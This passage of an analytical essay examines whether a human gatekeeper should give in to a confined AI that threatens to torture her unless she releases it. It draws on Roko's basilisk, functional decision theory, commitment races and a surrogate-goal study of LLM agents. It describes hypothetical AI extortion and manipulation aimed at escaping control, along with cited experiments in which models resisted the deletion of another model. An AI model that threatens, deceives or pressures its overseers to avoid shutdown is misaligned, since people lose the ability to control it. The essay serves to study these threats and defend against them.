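These experiments are not evidence that a model would retaliate. The models acted while they could still prevent the shutdown, whereas a retaliating AI would act after it had happened. The researchers also did not test whether a model would later hurt the person responsible. Any reluctance the models had to harm others should make them less likely to torture a gatekeeper. The findings bear more directly on R1, because a model that protects another from deletion could preserve a copy the gatekeeper thought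 she had destroyed.

### Nelson's proposal to deter a hostile AI

The idea that a later AI might punish what an earlier agent did began as a plan to protect people. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that humans could deter a hostile AI that did not yet exist. He imagined that in 2040 an AI whose only goal is to calculate a certain number to 400 decimal places escapes human control. It is about to turn the Earth into a computer, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson proposed making a public promise long before then:

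- If a friendly AI is built in 2040 instead, he will later ask it to simulate the hostile AI that might have existed.
- The simulated AI will have the same beliefs and observations as the real one would have had, up to the moment when it believes it is about to destroy humanity.
- If it goes ahead, he will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it spares humanity, he will let it finish.

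A real hostile AI would have read this promise and could not rule out being in the simulation. Suppose it has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it spares humanity, simulated or not, and a 99.9% chance if it destroys the real Earth. If *s* is its credence that it is in the simulation, destroying the Earth gives it a 99.9% × (1 − *s*) chance of finishing. It should spare humanity if *s* is above 0.9%.

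The plan works best on an AI that is easy to satisfy. An AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible would lose far more by sparing the Earth, and might not care about paperclips in a simulation. Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) lists other ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its builders might program it to assume that its world is real. It might also have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but still worth trying. He also suspected that Elga, who had argued that Dr. Evil should surrender, would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

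Later critics added that a hostile AI could rewrite itself to ignore such promises before reading any. A simulation of the AI would then show that punishing it was pointless. But the AI would gain nothing by this if Nelson were going to punish its simulated copy anyway.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea from Nelson's message to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which calls it "anthropic capture". Matolcsi rejects Soares's view that a superintelligence would not fall for it.

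Nelson's promise has the same weakness as the confined AI's threat. By the time he could keep it, humanity would be safe, and simulating a hostile AI that never existed would save nobody. His only reason to do it would be that he had given his word. That may be enough for a person who cares about keeping promises, and a friendly AI might help him, but the hostile AI would have to predict this from a message on a mailing list.

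In the 2010 debate about Armstrong's scene, one participant used Nelson's idea against the gatekeeper. He suggested that other AIs with the same goals might simulate her situation and torture her for refusing. They would do this to help their "counterfactual brethren", AIs that could have got free but didn't. He thought AIs with different goals might join in if they too would benefit from a general policy of releasing AIs.

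This would work like mutual insurance. Each AI that gets free uses some of its resources to punish people who kept others confined, and each confined AI benefits from the fear that this creates. But an AI that is already free gains nothing from punishing anyone, so it would do so only if it reasoned as functional decision theory recommends and if gatekeepers could tell that it would. AIs with different goals would find it even harder to share such a policy. An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing when a gatekeeper releases one that wants drawing pins, and if both were free, they would compete for the same metal.

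### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the most famous version of the idea on Less Wrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. Unlike the confined AI, the AI in his argument was supposed to be good. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Roko argued as follows:

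- (B1) Such an AI could prevent enormous harm, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible.
- (B2) People who foresaw that it would punish them for not helping would help more.
- (B3) So it might punish people who knew about the danger to humanity's future but gave less than all their spare income to reducing it.
- So nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way.

He thought people who had considered the argument were in most danger, because only they could have foreseen the punishment. Others therefore named the AI after the basilisk, a legendary creature that can kill with a glance.

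Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains B2 with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob exists. His program does things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice has read the program and is certain that somebody will run it, she has a reason to leave the money, even though Bob has never spoken to her. The threat fails if Bob follows causal decision theory, because Alice can then see in his code that he won't waste resources responding to a decision she has already made. Bob has a reason to carry out the threat only if he treats her accurate model of him as another place where his own decision procedure runs.

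Popular accounts often present the argument as a way to frighten people into donating to AI research, but *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko wanted the opposite. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the researchers' door, he answered, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Most users who replied rejected his argument.

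Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. In his comment at the time, he told people not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. The ban made the basilisk far more famous than the post alone would have, and outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky and the site's users believed in it. According to Alignment Forum, nobody who repeated that claim offered any evidence except the ban.

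In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version of the argument was right. He had been shocked that someone who believed he had found a dangerous idea would immediately publish it. He also worried that somebody might fix the argument, and he thought nobody would benefit from reading it. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that even if some decision theories allow a threat from the future to influence an agent, the agent would have to know a great deal about how the later AI decides. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even by trying. The AI would also much rather have people believe in the punishment than carry it out, since belief gives it everything it wants and punishment only uses up resources. To rule out a bluff, the agent would have to read the AI's actual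 program.

He also objected that a friendly AI would not torture people, because torture is contrary to the human values it is supposed to serve. That is a good reply to Roko, but it doesn't apply to our gatekeeper, since nobody claims that her AI's successors would be friendly. She is also worse off than Roko's readers because an actual AI has threatened her and a log probably records what she did. But she knows no more than they do about how the later AI will decide, so Yudkowsky's main objection applies to her too.

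### Later AIs that want the opposite

The journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* compares the argument with Pascal's wager. The reply that opposite threats cancel also applies here, because a later AI might punish the gatekeeper for releasing this one.

The opposite threat, that a later AI will punish her for the release, is weaker than it looks because the released AI will probably prevent rivals from appearing if it takes over.

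The consequences of refusing matter more. Many of the later AIs that might then take power would not share the confined AI's goals. Had she released the confined AI, it would have taken everything and they would never have existed, so they have as much reason to reward her as its successors have to punish her. Suppose that an AI with different goals has a 30% chance of taking power and, if it does, a 1% chance of giving her a reward worth 100. The expected value of the reward is 0.3, which exceeds the 0.002 × 90 = 0.18 that punishment adds to her expected loss on the middling estimates above. The 1% may seem too high, because an AI gains nothing by rewarding a favour it has already received, but the same reasoning also lowers the chance of revenge.

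The confined AI could also use the rivals as an argument for release. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* suggests that it might claim that only it can protect humanity from a basilisk. That would be a warning, not a threat, and the person deciding whether to release the AI would have to ask why it would protect anybody.

### Rewards for those who refuse

People can also change the gatekeeper's incentives, most simply by promising her a reward for refusing. On the middling estimates she should refuse anyway, but if the loss of 0.18 still troubles her, a pension could make up for it. In the punishment game her own death counted as a loss of 30, so a pension worth a hundredth as much to her as her life would be more than enough.

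Under the generous estimates, she would need much more compensation, because refusing leaves her 14.2 worse off than releasing the AI. That is nearly half the value of her life, and few pensions are worth that much. The laboratory might promise that a safe AI will one day give her a very long and happy life. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of this, the life has to be worth 14.2 / 0.2 = 71 to her to make up for the loss, which is more than twice what she would lose by dying now. That is possible for someone who values later years nearly as much as earlier ones.

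A pension from the laboratory is more believable than anything the confined AI offers, because courts can enforce it and the laboratory has a reputation to protect. The promise of a long life is less certain, because it depends on a safe AI that nobody has built yet. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI might also cancel out the effects of blackmail, so that no other AI would gain by attempting it. This could deter even AIs in other possible histories, but only if they could predict what the friendly AI would do.

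The laboratory can also make the punishment itself less likely. Deleting the AI's weights and every backup lowers the chance of R1, and keeping the gatekeeper's name out of the records lowers the chance of R2. The laboratory could also give ten people a switch each, only one of which works, so that not even they know who shut the AI down. A later AI that punished people as a policy would then have to punish nine who hadn't shut the AI down or punish nobody, though a vengeful AI might still punish all ten.

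A promise of rewards from a safe AI can come true only if somebody eventually releases an AI, so the confined AI can claim to be the promised safe AI.

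## Refusing threats as a policy

Suppose that T1 and T2 are both true, so the punishment would be worse for the gatekeeper than release, and she would suffer it if she refused. According to premise T3, yielding is then her best response, because it seems to be the smaller of two losses. But the AI threatened her because it expected to gain from doing so, and what it can expect to gain depends on how she responds to threats.

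In the 2010 web debate about Armstrong's story, Yudkowsky wrote that he would never find himself in such a situation, because he always presses the reset button. He meant that an AI able to simulate him would know that threatening him was pointless, not that he could save his copies by acting quickly. The AI might already have tortured them. Another participant replied that the AI could still threaten to torture people who closely resembled him but didn't press the button.

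### What a habit of refusing is worth

In the punishment game, the gatekeeper loses 10 if she releases the AI and 100 if it punishes her. Suppose that AIs threaten half of the gatekeepers who would yield and only 1% of those who would refuse, and that they always punish a refusal. The average losses are:

- Gatekeepers who yield: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Gatekeepers who refuse: 0.01 × 100 = 1

Refusing is the better policy as long as AIs threaten no more than 5% of the people who follow it. The limit is higher if release would be worse for the person, for instance because it might kill her, or if AIs don't always carry out their threats.

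| Her loss from release | Limit if AIs always punish refusal | Limit if they punish it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 40 | 20% | 40% |

A worse punishment lowers the limit. If the torture were ten times as bad, the limit would fall from 5% to 0.5%, so AIs would have to be much better at recognising people who refuse. For someone who counts every year of endless torture equally, the limit is zero, unless yielding also carries some risk of endless torture.

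Yudkowsky's policy is to switch the AI off if it makes a threat, which deters it more than saying no. A confined AI loses nothing by making a threat if the worst that can happen is that it stays confined. Suppose an AI that makes no threats has a 10% chance of getting out eventually and values freedom at 10, so that chance is worth 1. If the gatekeeper yields to a threat with probability *y* and otherwise shuts the AI down for good, threatening her is worth 10*y*, so the AI should keep quiet if *y* is below 10%. The policy doesn't work on an AI that expects its developers to delete it tomorrow, because it has no later chance of getting out to lose.

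Refusal also fails to deter anyone who would gain by carrying out the threat. A tenant who ignores an eviction notice because she never gives in to threats will lose her flat, since the landlord can let it to somebody else. An AI that enjoys torture would likewise gain from it even if the gatekeeper never yielded. One participant in the 2010 debate therefore suggested refusing an AI that tortures people to get concessions but bargaining with one that does it for pleasure. The reply was that an AI might have chosen long ago to start enjoying torture to strengthen its threat. To apply the suggested rule, the gatekeeper would have to know how the AI came to enjoy torture.

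### Two blackmail problems

Refusers lose 1 on average because one in every 100 loses 100 and the rest lose nothing. That one person could have lost only 10 by yielding, and decision theorists disagree about whether she should yield.

Yudkowsky and Soares examine a case in which a blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victims perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

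Under causal and evidential decision theory, a victim who receives the blackmail letter should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends the letter. A victim who follows functional decision theory compares the policies of paying and refusing. If the victim's decision procedure outputs "pay", the letter arrives and the victim loses $1,000. The blackmailer never starts the program or sends the letter if the procedure outputs "refuse", so the victim refuses.

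The theory sometimes recommends giving in. Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded. At 0.11% (the paper gives 0.011%, apparently a misprint), refusing would cost $1,100, and she should pay. The gatekeeper can tolerate far more errors, because the punishment is only 10 times as bad for her as release, while the blackmailer's threat is 1,000 times as bad as paying. Even if AIs always threatened people who would yield, functional theory would still favor refusing as long as they wrongly threatened less than 10% of refusers.

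The prediction must also depend on how she decides. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A follower of functional theory then takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her reasoning. Similarly, if the AI threatens every gatekeeper who has children, regardless of how they reason, refusing does not prevent the threat. Functional theory then gives the same advice as causal theory, to yield if the punishment is likely enough.

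Levinstein and Soares also analyse a stranger kind of blackmail. A homeowner fears that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether she has them. It then sends her a letter demanding $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay.

Under evidential theory she should pay when the letter arrives, because paying would be a sign that her house is sound. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If *P* is the probability that she has them, the expected values under functional theory are:

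- Pay: −$1,001,000 × *P* − $1,000 × (1 − *P*)
- Do not pay: −$1,000,000 × *P*

Paying always leaves her $1,000 worse off, so she should refuse under causal decision theory too. A habit of paying only changes which homeowners get letters, from those with termites to those with sound houses.

A confined AI could use the same trick even if it couldn't hurt anyone. It might truthfully tell the gatekeeper that either she will release it or some other AI will torture her, but not both. If the confined AI sends this message only when the message is true, a gatekeeper who follows evidential theory will release it, although releasing it does nothing to protect her from the other AI.

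### Whether to refuse once the threat has come

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The theory tells her to refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for her, because she has already been blackmailed.

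The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that she can see and that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and would have left the bomb out if she had expected the agent to take the left. The predictor's chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will learn what she chose. Under functional decision theory, she should take the box with the bomb, because people who would take the left box almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill finds this absurd, and it is hard not to agree.

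Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of their theory, functional decision theory, end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on the comparison. Among people who have already received a threat, followers of causal decision theory do better. Over a lifetime, followers of functional decision theory may do better because they receive fewer threats, although someone could equally persecute them for following it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

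He also doubts that the theory is well defined. Using it means working out what would happen if a fixed procedure gave an output it doesn't give, which is like working out what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of such questions, though they think the answers are clear in the cases they discuss.

The gatekeeper may not need to decide which decision theory is right. In MacAskill's example the agent can see the bomb, whereas the gatekeeper has only the AI's word that it will punish her. If she thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the AI has really bound itself to do so, she should refuse under causal theory too. The theories give different answers only if she has good evidence for the threat, and a confined AI would find it hard to give her any.

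Schwarz also suggests a way to resist blackmail without giving up causal theory, which is to care about something besides the loss itself. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer has a good reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows him will leave him alone. For the gatekeeper, let *q* be the chance that the AI punishes her and *d* her dislike of giving in. She should refuse if

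100*q* < 10 + *d*

At a *q* of 20%, a *d* of just over 10 is enough. If she is certain of the punishment, *d* has to be above 90, whereas her own death was counted as a loss of only 30. Few people are proud enough to value not giving in at three times their own life. Concern for everyone whom release would kill could more easily reach that level, and Schwarz too would build an agent that follows causal theory and cares about what happens to others.

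### Commitment races

So far the gatekeeper has set a policy first and the AI has adapted to it, but the AI could also set its policy first. One participant in the 2010 debate pointed out that a blackmailer might commit in advance to threatening everyone, whatever their policy on threats. The table lists the gatekeeper's payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI threatens only people who would yield | AI threatens everyone |
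|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0, 0 | −100, −1 |
| She yields | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |

If the AI knows that she will refuse whatever it does, it should leave her alone, because it gets 0 instead of −1. If she knows that the AI will threaten and punish her whatever her policy is, she should yield and lose 10 instead of 100. Each of them does better if the other has to take their policy as given. If both commit without knowing that the other has, they end up in the top right-hand cell, the worst outcome for both.

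Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when such agents each hurry to commit first. He focuses on agents who consider only the expected consequences of their acts, not how they got into a situation. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they themselves give in to any credible threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same.

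By "first", Kokotajlo means that an agent commits before it learns about the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. The more an agent thinks about its opponent, the more likely it is to discover a commitment that it then has to respect, so it has a reason to bind itself early, while it still knows little. He imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as an attack, and they are locked into a war that neither wanted.

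He isn't certain this is a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an agent could escape the pressure by refusing to simulate its opponent until it had committed itself, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the method can stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

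People don't fit Kokotajlo's description very well. They hold grudges and often refuse an insulting demand even when accepting it would leave them better off. An AI that bound itself to threaten everyone would therefore meet some people who would refuse without calculating anything. Suppose some gatekeepers always refuse, the rest yield, and the AI can't tell them apart. With the payoffs of the punishment game, the AI gains by threatening them all if more than one in eleven yield. A gatekeeper who would refuse but can't show it therefore avoids being threatened only if nearly everyone else would refuse too.

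The gatekeeper can improve her position by making her policy public before the conversation starts. A laboratory could announce that it shuts down any AI that threatens its staff, and arrange for someone else to do it if the gatekeeper hesitates. An AI that read about this rule before committing itself to carrying out a threat would have no reason to make one. An AI that had already committed itself might still carry out the threat if it ever got free.

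### Yielding some of the time

Yudkowsky doubts that rational agents would join a commitment race. He illustrates his alternative with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Suppose you think $5 each is fair and the proposer offers you $4, keeping $6. Always accepting would invite unfair offers, but always refusing would lose you money whenever someone honestly disagrees with you about what is fair. So you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer half. By the same rule, you accept an offer of $1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

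The same method works on threats. In the punishment game, if the gatekeeper yields less than one time in eleven, the AI loses by threatening her. The more the AI would lose by punishing her, the more often she can give in without making threats worthwhile for it.

| AI's loss from punishing her | She must yield less than | Her average loss when threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never yield | 100 |
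| 1 | 9% of the time | 92 |
| 10 | 50% | 55 |
| 90 | 90% | 19 |

Yielding some of the time is useful when the threatener also has a lot to lose. Countries on the brink of war might avoid most wars this way without making threats profitable. It helps the gatekeeper much less, because the AI loses only 1 by punishing her. Yielding one time in eleven reduces her average loss from 100 to 92 and creates a 9% chance that she ends the world.

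That limit is too high when the AI is confined, because it can punish her only if it gets out. If it has a 10% chance of escaping after she refuses, its expected loss from punishing her falls from 1 to 0.1, and she must yield less than about 1% of the time. The AI may also get several attempts. If it can threaten ten gatekeepers in turn, and each yields one time in twelve, the chance that one of them lets it out is 58%.

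She would also need a source of chance that the AI can't predict. If the AI could predict her dice rolls, it would threaten her only when the roll would lead her to yield. Levinstein and Soares make a related point about a man choosing between two cities when Death can predict his choice and meet him there. He can survive half the time if he decides by flipping a truly random coin, but he would gain nothing from a method that looked random but that Death could predict.

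### Surrogate goals

Every policy described so far leaves some chance that a threatener will misjudge its victim and carry out the threat. A surrogate goal is meant to make carrying out the threat harmless. The victim's agent, usually an AI acting for a person or company, learns to care about preventing some harmless event as much as preventing the real harm. Threateners can then threaten to cause the harmless event instead.

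Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing. But she has to believe that the agent cares about the burning, and she has no particular reason to prefer it to buying advertisements. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the advertising threat.

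*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow such a goal. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers normally sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured how closely a model's rate of yielding to the money-burning threat matched its usual rate of yielding to the ordinary one.

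They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** that explains the surrogate goal and tells the model to follow it.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples in which the model answers both kinds of threat alike.
- **Three separate steps.** One prompt detects a money-burning threat, another rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version without mentioning surrogate goals.
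- **The same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.**

Fine-tuning matched the usual responses best. The three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also wanted the models to ignore burning money when nobody was making a threat, so they wrote another 1,216 scenarios to test this.

| Method | Match with usual responses to threats | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
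|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without it | Much worse | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it has the fewest side effects. It had little or no effect on the models' scores in tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, mostly because the model refused more questions.

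The models were already old when the paper came out. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. In the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts before testing. Some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The models could only yield or refuse, and no real opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, covers a wider family of such arrangements, meant to leave every party better off, and cautions that evidence from current AIs may not carry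 over to later ones.

A surrogate goal would require a human gatekeeper to dread the burning of a small pile of banknotes as much as endless torture, and she can't simply decide to do that. A laboratory could replace her with an AI that has such a goal, but this would only make the threat harmless if it were carried out after a refusal. It wouldn't change the chance that the gatekeeper yields. Bob can tolerate losing a market occasionally, but the laboratory can't tolerate even one release of the confined AI.

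### What kidnappings show

Governments have argued for decades about whether to pay for hostages, and kidnapping records offer some evidence on whether refusing prevents threats. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

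In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), Brian Michael Jenkins of the RAND Corporation found little convincing evidence that the American policy of refusing concessions protects Americans from kidnappers.

The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Brandt, George and Sandler estimate what happens after kidnappers get what they want. Jenkins asks whether a declared policy makes kidnappers avoid the citizens of one country. A ransom could encourage more kidnappings everywhere without leading kidnappers to choose victims by nationality. Kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach, and they may expect a family or an employer to pay even if the government won't. Some want publicity more than money, and an American hostage can bring them plenty of it. Researchers in both cases also have to separate the effect of concessions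 from the effects of other changes, such as a civil war that makes kidnapping easier and ransoms more common.

A gatekeeper refusing an AI's threat is only loosely comparable to someone refusing to pay a ransom. Refusing a ransom is supposed to deter kidnappers by teaching them that the next kidnapping won't pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people may feel so strongly that they shouldn't give in because yielding once encourages others to try. It adds that carrying out a threat makes the threatener's later threats more believable. Neither effect matters much to a gatekeeper who faces one AI once. If she yields, the world probably ends, leaving no next victim to protect, and a confined AI has little use for a reputation. Other AIs might learn from her example, though.

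The effect also seems too small to give a selfish gatekeeper a reason to refuse. When the punishment is ten times as bad for her as release, refusing is the better policy only if people who yield receive more than ten times as many threats as people who refuse. The estimates don't measure that ratio directly, but an 87% increase is less than a doubling, and nothing in them suggests a tenfold difference. Her refusal could still prevent threats much more effectively than a government's does, because an AI that has talked to her for hours may know how she will answer, while a kidnapper has little besides the hostage's nationality from which to predict a government's answer.
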